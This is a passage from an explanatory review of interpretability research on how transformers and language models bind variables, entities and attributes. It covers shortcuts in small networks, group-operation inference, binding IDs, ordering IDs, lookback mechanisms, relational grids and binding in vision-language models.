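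The network learned this late. Its accuracy on the permitted positions rose sharply around step 5,300, but until about step 14,500 it failed completely on sums of two variables with b in one of its forbidden positions. In a second run, the variable that lagged was k. For about 9,000 steps, then, the network appeared to have learned a rule about variables, but its rule did not yet cover all of them.

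### Why the shortcut stays

Wu and colleagues' network kept its line-1 shortcut, but its line-2 shortcut faded. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two assignments, an early layer sends the digit straight to the final position. Swapping the network's state there changed the answer more than 80 per cent of the time throughout training. The chain-following mechanism takes over only when the line-1 shortcut would give the wrong answer.

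The shortcut reduces accuracy on programs of unfamiliar length. When the answer was on line 2 or later, the network performed well on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. These programs look like the easiest, but the network apparently fails on them because it uses a shortcut tuned to one length where its general mechanism would have done better.

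This differs from the best-known account of how networks learn to generalize. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It memorized the training sums, gradually built a general method, and then lost the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last stage to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight, so that only weights that training keeps reinforcing survive.

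The difference may come from weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues set to 1 and Wu and colleagues set to 0.0001. It could also arise because a table of memorized sums takes many weights, while the line-1 shortcut takes few and is still correct on the programs it handles. Wu and colleagues did not vary the weight decay, so their results can't separate these explanations.

A different task provides some evidence for the first explanation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. All of them were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of string. But some judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that could not have produced such high accuracy on the familiar ones. This happened only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues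 suspect that these networks picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

Architecture may matter too. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) compares two small transformers on a similar task with chains of assignments. A version of BERT learned a shortcut in which every position attended to a single token in the first clause, and traces of the shortcut remained after training on a new variant of the task. A version of ALBERT, which reuses its weights in every layer, learned a general solution. A possible explanation is that following a chain means repeating one operation, which ALBERT has to learn only once.

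As for why shortcuts come first, Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation based on how attention learns. A head gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the right token has score s and a distracting token has a much higher score s′. The weight A on the right token, and the training signal that could raise its score, then behave like

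$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}\right| \;\propto\; A \;\approx\; e^{-(s'-s)},$$

where 𝓛 is the network's error. With a gap of 5, the right token gets less than 1 per cent of the attention, and the signal shrinks in proportion. Learning stalls until the distraction weakens, then feeds on itself, which would look like a sudden jump. In a small transformer that Zhao and Du trained on variable assignments, attention did start out stuck on tokens such as the equals sign, and accuracy rose quickly once it moved to the variables. But their distractors are punctuation, while Wu and colleagues' network was distracted by a digit that was often the right answer, so the explanation carries over only by analogy.

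### Algebra with letters that keep changing

A line such as k = 4 defines k. Todd and colleagues gave their network no such lines. Its input shows only how letters combine with each other, and it has to predict how two of them combine in a new case.

The letters stand for the elements of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so (xy)z equals x(yz). One element, the identity, must leave every other unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that takes it back to the identity. A clock with four hours is a small example: its elements are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the operation is addition modulo 4, and 0 is the identity. If d stands for 0, k for 1, b for 2 and m for 3, the full table is:

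| | d | k | b | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | d | k | b | m |
| **k** | k | b | m | d |
| **b** | b | m | d | k |
| **m** | m | d | k | b |

The network reads facts from this table in random order, such as "kb = m" and "bb = d", and then has to complete a fact such as "km =". The right answer is d, because 1 + 3 wraps round to 0. In the next sequence k might stand for 0, so the answer would be m.

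Sixteen letters represented elements of cyclic and dihedral groups. The cyclic groups, which work like clock arithmetic, had three to ten elements. The dihedral groups describe the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon, and in them xy and yx may differ. Each training sequence had 200 facts and could mix several groups, each with its own letters. The main network had four layers with eight attention heads each.

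The network can't determine which number k stands for, however much evidence it sees. Exchanging k and m throughout the table above gives the same table, so k could be 1 or 3. The network therefore can't dereference k as Wu and colleagues' network does, but it doesn't need to, because the answer is also a letter. Renaming the letters should rename the answer too, whereas renaming the variables in Wu and colleagues' programs leaves the answer as the same digit.

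Given enough facts, the network was almost always right. But by the end of a sequence it could answer about 90 per cent of queries by copying an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on sequences that never contained the queried fact or its reverse, and it still did almost perfectly. They considered five ways to find an answer, and built test sequences for each:

| Strategy | Facts in the sequence | Query and answer | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 200 facts |
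|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | kb = m | kb → m | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | kb = m | bk → m | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | dm = m | dk → k | 99% | 98% |
| Closure-based cancellation | kk = b, dm = m, bm = k | km → d | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | kb = m, kk = b, bb = d | km → d | 60% | 40% |

The last row works because m = kb, so km = k(kb) = (kk)b = bb = d. The network is clearly bad at this, and some of its successes may come from other strategies, because the team removed only duplicate and reversed facts from these sequences. Versions with other numbers of layers or heads, or with wider vectors, scored between 52 and 88 per cent on this task, although all of them did well overall.

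### Copying

Todd and colleagues used interventions to test whether the network uses the first four strategies. For verbatim copying, they patched each head's output from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it was not. Patching head 3.6, in the last layer, raised the probability of the copied letter by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. Head 3.6 attends to the answer of the matching fact and raises the score of that letter.

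The same head does the commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48. If the exact fact is missing, the head attends to the reversed fact and copies its answer. That answer is always right in cyclic groups but often wrong in dihedral groups, where the head copies it anyway. In a test on dihedral groups where only the reversed fact was available, the letter the head promoted most was the correct answer 32.5 per cent of the time and the letter it was attending to 97 per cent of the time. When the team added a second copy of a fact with a false answer, the head promoted both answers.

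This network therefore also has a persistent shortcut. When given enough facts, it answers nearly all dihedral group problems correctly, so other components must be correcting head 3.6.

### Recognizing the identity

If either letter in the query is the identity, the answer is the other letter. For "dk =", where d is the identity, head 3.1 raises the scores of both d and k. Head 3.6, which has nothing to copy here, attends to earlier facts such as "dm = m" and lowers the score of d, so the network answers k.

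Todd and colleagues could trigger each step separately. They found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates queries with an identity from queries without one. When they shifted the output along this direction on 5,000 queries without an identity, the network answered with one of the two queried letters 99.2 per cent of the time and gave the two nearly equal scores. To separate the scores, they added a false fact that presented one of the letters as the identity. When this was the left-hand letter, the network answered with the right-hand one in 96.1 per cent of cases. When it was the right-hand letter, the network answered with the left-hand one in 79.6 per cent. The false fact alone tended to cause wrong answers, but shifting the output in the opposite direction restored the correct answer 97 per cent of the time.

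### Ruling out the other letters

In a group, two different elements combined with the same third element never give the same result, so, as in sudoku, no letter appears twice in a row or column of the table. Cancellation uses this rule to eliminate answers. To complete "km =", the network can collect every letter seen together with k or m, here b, d, k and m, and cross out the answers already taken in k's row and m's column. "kk = b" rules out b, "dm = m" rules out m, and "bm = k" rules out k, which leaves d.

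If the network stores the candidate letters separately from the eliminated ones, it should be possible to swap one set without changing the other. Suppose the base sequence has candidates b, k, m and p and has eliminated b, k and m, so its answer is p. The source sequence has candidates b, d, k and m and has eliminated b, d and k, so its answer is m. If we give the base the source's candidates, the answer should be d, which neither sequence would produce alone. The team searched for directions in the last attention layer's output that would have this effect, and a set of 16 gave the predicted answer in 99.8 per cent of cases.

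Swapping the eliminated letters worked only about 75 per cent of the time. Almost all the failures involved queries with an identity, and once the team excluded those queries, the score was nearly perfect. The exclusion fits the earlier evidence that the network answers identity queries differently, though dropping failures after seeing them would normally be suspicious. Two heads do much of the crossing out. One attends mainly to answers in the same row and the other to answers in the same column, and both lower the scores of the letters they find.

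Sixteen matches the number of letters, as did the 26 directions in Wu and colleagues' network. Todd and colleagues trained probes on the two sets of directions to detect whether a given letter was a candidate or had been eliminated. A probe trained for one letter did no better than chance on the others, so each letter seems to have its own direction. The letters are not perfectly interchangeable inside the network. Training never used the letter a as an identity, and the probe for whether a had been eliminated was right only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 87 per cent for the other letters.

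### The order of learning and new kinds of algebra

The skills appeared in much the same order in every training run:

1. The network learned where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group, and guessed among them. At about the same time it began to promote both letters in a query, which is enough to get around half of the identity queries right.
3. It learned verbatim copying, quite suddenly, and then commutative copying.
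4. It gradually learned to recognize identities and to cancel, both at once. Todd and colleagues suggest that these came together because both involve lowering the score of a letter.
5. It solved some associative problems.

Guessing a member of the right group is a bit like the first phase in Wu and colleagues' study, when the network guessed a digit. But here the later skills build on the early guess, which supplies the candidates that cancellation then narrows down.

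The network was also almost perfect on three eight-element groups that were not in its training data. It did well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or inverses. On quasigroups, where no letter repeats in a row or column but the operation need not be associative, it never got above 50 per cent when copying was impossible. However, it reached 100 per cent with about 50 facts on the quasigroup problems that cancellation can solve. This is good evidence that the network learned cancellation as a general procedure, not as something about particular groups. Accuracy was close to zero on magmas, but magmas obey no rules, so the other facts give no information about the missing one. All these tests used the same 16 letters as in training, so they tested new structures but not new tokens.

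### Why the network does not learn a code for numbers

Networks that add numbers with fixed meanings often learn something quite different. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the embedding of a number x contains cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. In other words, it places the number on a circle. Later layers add two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(w(x+y)) = \cos(wx)\cos(wy) - \sin(wx)\sin(wy).$$

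Each possible answer z then gets a score built from terms like cos(w(x + y − z)), which are largest when z is the correct sum. On the four-hour clock, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 would sit at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and adding 1 and 3 would make a full turn back to 0. Nanda and colleagues found five such circles, each with a different value of w. Removing all five reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of circles to a competition inside each neuron, whose outcome depends on the random starting weights.

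This works only if the embedding of k always puts k at the same angle. In Todd and colleagues' task, k might belong at 90 degrees in one sequence and at 0 in the next. The average of its four possible positions is the centre of the circle, so training doesn't favour any particular angle.

That rules out a periodic code in the embeddings, but the network could still compute the angles from the facts and write them into the residual stream later. It would first have to infer the group's size, since cyclic groups of different sizes need different angles, and it would need another method for dihedral groups. Training puts little pressure on the network to learn this, because the two kinds of copying already solve about 80 per cent of training queries. Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each of the five strategies and found that together the programs could solve 84.7 per cent of the queries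 that copying can't, averaged over sequences of different lengths. The network solved 87.3 per cent. This leaves little for a hidden number code to explain, although the totals could be similar even if the programs and the network solved partly different queries.

Exoo and colleagues' network is a useful comparison because it handles both numbers, which always mean the same thing, and variables, which don't. The first layer copies each variable's name to the number that follows it in an assignment, and copies the names in the sum to the equals sign at the end. The second layer finds the numbers whose names match those at the equals sign and copies them there. The network then adds them on circles, as Nanda and colleagues' does, using the same circuit whether the sum is b + 19 or 17 + 19. On its own, this circuit gives the right answer for 99.94 per cent of all pairs of numbers. The network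 thus learned a periodic code for numbers and a matching procedure for variables.

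## How do language models track which thing goes with which?

The small networks that Wu and colleagues and Todd and colleagues trained had only one task to learn. A language model trained on ordinary text has to bind things too, whenever a passage mentions two of the same kind:

```
Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?
```

To answer "Ann", a model needs a record that Ann goes with pie and Pete with jam. This record has to be in the vectors the model computes as it processes the text, because the facts hold only in this text and its weights can't supply them. Researchers have proposed several forms for the record, which differ in how much they depend on the names.

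### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model marks an entity, such as a person, and its attribute, such as the food that person loves, with the same hidden tag, called a binding ID. If Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, Pete and jam get tag 0, and Ann and pie get tag 1. To determine who loves pie, the model selects the person whose tag matches pie's.

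The tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here e is an entity, a is an attribute, and k is the number of the pair. The vector f_E(Ann) stands for Ann in any text, and b_E(1) marks her as a member of pair 1. The vector at "pie" is f_A(pie) + b_A(1). Entities and attributes have different tag vectors, so the model must have learned that b_E(1) goes with b_A(1).

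Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob lived in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lived. The experiments are easier to follow with Pete and Ann as the example.

They first replaced single vectors. When they replaced the vector at "jam" with one from another text, in which the first person loves ham, the model paired Pete with ham and still paired Ann with pie, as expected. They then changed where vectors appeared to be without changing their contents, which is possible because these models use position only when an attention head compares two tokens. If the model matched people to foods by position, exchanging the apparent positions of Pete and Ann should reverse the answers, but it made almost no difference. Moving the attributes had a small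 effect, but only because the model slightly favours whichever attribute comes later, whoever it belongs to.

The most direct test swapped the tags. Nobody can observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) alone, but averaging over 500 texts gives their difference, Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding Δ to the vector at "jam" turns f_A(jam) + b_A(0) into f_A(jam) + b_A(1), which gives jam Ann's tag. Subtracting Δ from the vector at "pie" gives pie Pete's tag. The model should then get both questions wrong. Swapping the entity tags as well makes the pairs match again, so the model should get both questions right.

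| Accuracy, judged by the original text | No change | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Question about the second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had no such effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above. The scores slightly overstate how well the model does, because they count only the attributes in the text as possible answers and correct for the preference for later ones.

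Feng and Steinhardt also tested questions that, like "Who loves pie?", go from the attribute to the person rather than from the person to the attribute. Their texts described people, their countries and their hobbies. On questions such as "Who from Italy likes hunting?", accuracy was 1.00 with no swap, at most 0.03 after one swap and 0.99 after both.

The tags also carried over between tasks. Using texts with three pairs, the team erased the tags in the capitals task and put in tag differences measured on the same task or on a different one. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the same task, 0.80 with those from texts about favourite foods, and 0.71 with those from texts about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 0.33. The model therefore seems to use the same set of tags for foods, cities and shapes.

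If this account is right, renaming Ann to Sue changes f_E and leaves b_E alone. The swap supports this, because a difference averaged over many names worked on whichever names the test happened to use. But all the names came from one list of common ones, so the test says little about unfamiliar tokens. (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter design for networks trained from scratch, measuring the tags on half of the entities and testing them on the rest.)

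Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the model didn't use binding IDs. They gave a fine-tuned model multiple-choice options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review that it had to classify. They then replaced only the vectors at the end of each option's text with those from a prompt where the two letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. If the model had used binding IDs, the replacement would have had no effect, because the option's wording and the number of the pair are the same in both prompts. The vector at the end of "Negative" therefore contained the letter itself, so it changes whenever the letter does.

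### Order of mention

The binding-ID experiments don't show how the model assigns the tags. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that this depends heavily on the order in which things are mentioned. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes (coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and so on), then continued with "Box Z contains the". They took the vector at the box's letter in this last phrase and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the main direction sorted the boxes from first-mentioned to last-mentioned. They call this signal the ordering ID.

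They then pushed the vector for the first box along that direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, the second object, and two steps changed it to map, the third. The control was imprecise. In this example, three steps gave map again, and four skipped the next object. But on average, each object became most likely at roughly the number of steps matching its place in the list. In the running example, one step would make the model treat Pete as the second person, so it would answer "pie" when asked what Pete loves.

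This could be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters, because they moved vectors after the model had written the tags. Order could decide which tag a word gets, and the word's place could stop mattering once the tag is in the vector. Order also differs from position in the text. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of their lists, which moved every box later in the text without changing the order. The direction followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the amount of filler.

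However, an ordering ID is not itself a binding. When the team rewrote the texts so that no object was in a box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the direction still sorted the items almost as well. The model apparently numbers items as they come up, which helps with binding because the first object usually goes with the first box.

Renaming everyone in a text leaves the ordering IDs unchanged. In "Max loves cod, Sue loves ham", Max is the first person mentioned and Sue is the second, so they get the same IDs as the two people in the original. Reordering the original to "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" keeps the facts the same but changes each person's ID.

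### Lookbacks

Numbering the words doesn't explain how a model gets from a number to an answer, but earlier studies had found parts of that process. According to *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), Belinda Li and others used probes in 2021 to read the changing states of entities from a model's vectors. Three later studies, including one by Yang and colleagues, found that models rely on a small set of attention heads to track an entity's position. Prakash and colleagues set out to trace the whole process in Llama-3-70B.

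They describe a pattern they call a lookback. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query vector, made at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier one. In a lookback, the model first copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored with the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position that needs the payload. Because the pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, the two vectors match, and the head copies the payload to the pointer's position.

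With the question "What does Ann love?", the account runs like this:

1. "Ann" gets the number "second person" and "pie" gets "second food".
2. The model copies "second person" to the token "pie", where it serves as an address. The payload beside it is "second food".
3. The question mentions Ann, so the final position receives the pointer "second person". It matches the address at "pie" and retrieves "second food".
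4. "Second food" now acts as a pointer in its turn. It leads back to "pie", and this time the head retrieves the word.

The model has to build these addresses before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this makes lookbacks useful to learn, because the same stored addresses can help answer many possible questions.

Their evidence comes from stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. To test the last step, they paired each story with another that reversed the order of the people and used new drinks. In the running example, the base would be the original text and the source "Ann loves ham, Pete loves cod". Both would be followed by "What does Ann love?", so the base answer is pie and the source answer is ham. If the final position's vector already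 contains the word, copying it from source to base should give ham. If the vector contains only "first food", the answer should be jam, which is wrong for both texts.

The swap produced the equivalent of jam between layers 34 and 52, and after layer 56 it produced the equivalent of ham in all 80 stories. So the final position holds a number for about twenty layers before it holds a word. Similar swaps located the numbers for people and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. The team found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama, though they used only stories that the models had answered correctly.

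A pointer such as "second person" contains no name, but the model still needs the name to find the pointer. To convert the "Ann" in the question into "second person", it must match the word to its earlier occurrence. This conversion works equally well for every name only if the matching does, and a token that rarely appeared in training may have an embedding that makes it harder to match.

### Three ways to find Ann

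With two or three pairs, order of mention predicts the models' answers very well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried up to 20 groups, most of them with three members (one task has people playing kinds of music on instruments), and found that position was only one of three things the final vector carried. For "Who loves pie?", the three mechanisms are:

- **Positional.** The pointer is "second clause", and the model retrieves whoever is there.
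- **Lexical.** The pointer is "pie", and the model retrieves the person from the clause with pie in it.
- **Reflexive.** The pointer is "Ann", and it leads back to the token "Ann".

The last one is useful, even though a model with a pointer to Ann would seem to have the answer already, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, which hasn't come up yet, so a search for "pie" won't lead to it. But the vector at "pie" can contain a pointer to Ann. When the question mentions pie, the model can fetch that pointer from the earlier "pie", pass it to the final position and follow it to the name.

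Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking it. A reflexive pointer has to come from the text, while a lexical one needs only the word in the question. When the answer was the first item in its group, preventing the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token just after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came later in its group, so that the lexical mechanism could help, accuracy was still 90 per cent even when they blocked the question word's attention to every listed item in every layer.

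The team told the three apart with paired texts like the earlier ones about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim. The same design works for a "who" question:

```
Base:    Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves pie?
Source:  Tim loves ale, Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam, Pete loves tea. Who loves jam?
```

The base answer is Ann and the source answer is Joe. The swap replaces the base's vector at the final position, just before the model retrieves a word.

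| What the copied vector carries | Answer in the base |
|---|---|
| "Third clause" (positional) | Tim |
| "Jam" (lexical) | Pete |
| A pointer to "Joe" (reflexive) | Joe |
| Nothing relevant | Ann |

The answer "Joe" is ambiguous, because the model would also give it if the vector already contained the finished word. The team therefore used sources whose answer did not occur in the base, for example a source with Max in place of Joe. A finished answer would make the model reply "Max", while a pointer to Max would have nothing to point to in the base. The model did not give the absent word. The same swap one layer later did produce it, so the model was able to name a word missing from the text. The vector must therefore have held a pointer before that layer.

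The team ran the main experiment on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. Across models, position controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or the end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the smallest Gemma model's answers, and the other two mechanisms became more important. The reflexive one dominated when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who loves pie?", and the lexical one when it came last. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from a group one or two places away from the position in the copied vector. Adding filler text to the shorter lists changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

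Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers pick out, the candidate answer in group i gets the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to a single group. In the four-clause example, the positional term might add 1.0 to Tim, 0.6 each to his neighbours Ann and Joe, and 0.1 to Pete. If the lexical bonus for Pete is 0.3 and the reflexive bonus for Joe is 1.2, the totals are 1.8 for Joe, 1.0 for Tim, 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Pete, so the model should answer Joe.

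They fitted the weights to the smallest Gemma model's behaviour on 20 groups, then compared the formula's predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The formula scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical probabilities). The 95 per cent agreement that the paper reports is this score, not the share of cases in which the formula and the model give the same answer.

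A formula that used position alone and put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, which is worse than giving all 20 candidates equal probability (0.50). This score understates the role of position, because the formula assigns no probability to nearby groups. When the probability was spread in a bell curve instead, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where in its group the answer was. Much of the improvement therefore comes from treating the positional signal as blurred. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the rest, and which one matters depends on the question. When the answer came first in its group, leaving out the lexical term barely changed the score (0.94), while leaving out the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69.

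Inserting filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and slightly strengthened the positional one, though it also made the positional one less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

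Renaming affects the three pointers differently. If the running example becomes "Max loves cod, Sue loves ham. Who loves ham?", the positional pointer is still "second clause", but the lexical pointer changes from "pie" to "ham" and the reflexive one from "Ann" to "Sue". The model can still answer correctly, because the words in the text have changed too, but only if it can represent and match the new words as well as the old ones. In terms of Işık and Li's equation, the positional pointer is invariant and the other two are at best equivariant.

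The sources with absent words show the difference because they effectively rename one text without renaming the other. In those cases, the lexical and reflexive pointers failed, and the model relied on noisy positional information. This suggests that unfamiliar names should cause the most errors in the middle of long lists, where position is least reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this, since they drew their words from sets of 23 to 80 familiar items.

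### A grid of entities and relations

One number per pair is not enough if the text has more to say about each person: "Pete loves jam and hates tea. Ann loves pie and hates ale." Both jam and tea go with Pete, in different ways. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that models use two numbers here, one for the entity and one for the relation:

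| | Relation 1 (loves) | Relation 2 (hates) |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity 1 (Pete)** | jam | tea |
| **Entity 2 (Ann)** | pie | ale |

Dai and colleagues used stories about subjects such as jobs, cities and where products come from. Each story had three entities and four relations, and a language model had rewritten it into more natural prose. The team took the vectors at the attributes in layer 15 of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and used a form of linear regression to predict the two numbers from them. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the best two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

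A regression shows only that the information is there, so the team also intervened. They used questions like "like Pete to jam, Ann to?", where the model must infer the relation from the example and the answer is "pie". They moved the vector at "pie" in the text to thousands of points across the grid and measured how strongly the model favoured "pie" as its answer. The score was highest inside pie's own cell and fell off smoothly outside it. In effect, the model answered with whatever occupied the cell for entity 2 and relation 1.

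The cell's two coordinates seem to come from different words in the question, the relation from "jam" and the entity from "Ann". Dai and colleagues shifted each coordinate separately. Moving "jam" one step along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the next column, here ale. Shifting the entity coordinate at "Ann" had the corresponding effect, as did shifting either coordinate at the final token. As a control, they also disturbed the attributes' vectors. Accuracy fell sharply when the disturbance was along the grid's directions but barely changed when it was along random ones.

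Word order could also produce a grid, if the model merely counted attributes within each sentence. To test this, the team shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, as in "Ann hates ale and loves pie", and in other stories removed some of them. They kept the numbering from the first entity's sentence, so "loves" remained relation 1. A regression fitted to the altered stories explained around 80 per cent of the variation in the originals' numbers, and the reverse also held. The relation number thus behaves like a role, recording that pie is something Ann loves wherever "pie" appears in the sentence.

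It is not a pure index, though. Attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar places in the grid. The grid's position also varied with the subject of the story, so a regression fitted to one subject often did poorly on another. Adding the average difference between the two subjects' vectors improved the fit, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared structure. But their formula uses a separate correction for each cell, and choosing the correction requires knowing the cell in advance, so the fit would probably improve somewhat even without shared structure.

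In one test, what the model had learned about CEOs in general hardly affected the entity number. The test used texts about a nurse and a CEO in which the reader has to work out from their countries of residence which of them is male and which is female. The entity number read from the vector at "female" identified the right person 95 per cent of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94 per cent when it went against it. Changing the job titles is a mild kind of renaming, since both are common words, but a model could easily have gone wrong on it.

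### When the facts change

In the example so far, Ann loves pie throughout, so the pairing never changes. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a harder task in which objects move between boxes. According to the 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues, Kim and Schuster found that language models can learn to track such changes, but that models trained only on text did so inconsistently and got worse as the task became more complex.

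Two studies from 2026 look at how models update a binding. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on the new binding and uses it when the model is asked about the entity. Both the queries and the keys of these heads carry the binding in Gemma, but mainly the keys do in Llama. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models handle putting an object into a box much like ordinary binding, while removing an object attaches a tag that suppresses it as an answer for every box. If models handled tastes in the same way, "Pete no longer loves jam" would make "jam" a less likely answer even to a question about somebody else who loves it.

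A single token may also have to carry information about two entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports separate slots for the current and previous entities, and finds that models can use the previous-entity slot only in limited ways. The models it examined internally struggled with a task that seems to need both slots. Newer frontier models succeeded at the task, so they may bind in ways that none of these experiments has described. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes another index, which marks the setting in which a statement holds, such as somebody's belief.

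### Binding in images

A model that takes images as input has to bind colours to shapes to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a". In layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads compute the location of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned yet. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then use this location to retrieve the object's colour and shape, in the way that models use order of mention in text.

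The team tested this with the same arithmetic as Feng and Steinhardt. They measured the average difference between the keys at two locations, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. When they made this change in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. It did so far less often when they changed earlier layers.

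The colours and shapes of objects can affect a model's location signal, even though a location doesn't depend on those features, just as "second clause" doesn't depend on names. When the objects in a three-by-three grid shared colours and shapes, the model's accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.99 when they were all distinct. In a four-by-four grid it was 0.59, compared with 0.79. The location signal was also weaker in the images with shared features. Replacing it with an average signal from the images with distinct objects raised accuracy to 0.94 and 0.70, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. So an index that contains no features can still be affected by them, because the model has to compute it from an image in which similar objects interfere with each other.

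*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the location signal to two sources. The main one is the vision encoder, which first turns the image into vectors, and the language model adds a weaker signal. Strengthening these signals corrected binding errors on natural images too. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) also links the errors to interference between objects that share features. People avoid the same kind of error by attending to one object at a time, and the paper examines a similar approach for models, training them to point at each object in turn by writing out its coordinates.

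## Do language models apply rules to roles or to tokens?

When a text states that Ann loves pie, a model only has to keep track of the pairing of Ann with pie. Completing an ABA pattern is harder, because the model must work out from a few examples that the third item repeats the first, then apply that rule to new tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that language models convert the tokens into roles, predict the next role, and convert that role back into a token. A later replication mostly supports this account, although in some models the signal for a role still depends partly on the tokens.

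Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B and prompts like this one, where the right answer is "ks":

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

Because the tokens are random, associations between particular tokens can't help the model. After two examples, it answered 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts correctly. The tokens all came from the vocabulary the model was trained with, so this did not test unseen tokens.

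### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence. Each head matches its query to the keys at earlier positions, as in a lookback, and copies the information stored there (the value vector).

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act on the third item of each example. At the second "iac", the query contains the token's identity, so it matches the key at the first "iac". But the value there contains only the token's place in the example. The head therefore marks the second "iac" as a repeat of the first item, and puts the same mark on the second "ptest". The idea comes from the Abstractor, a transformer variant that keeps relations separate from tokens by design.

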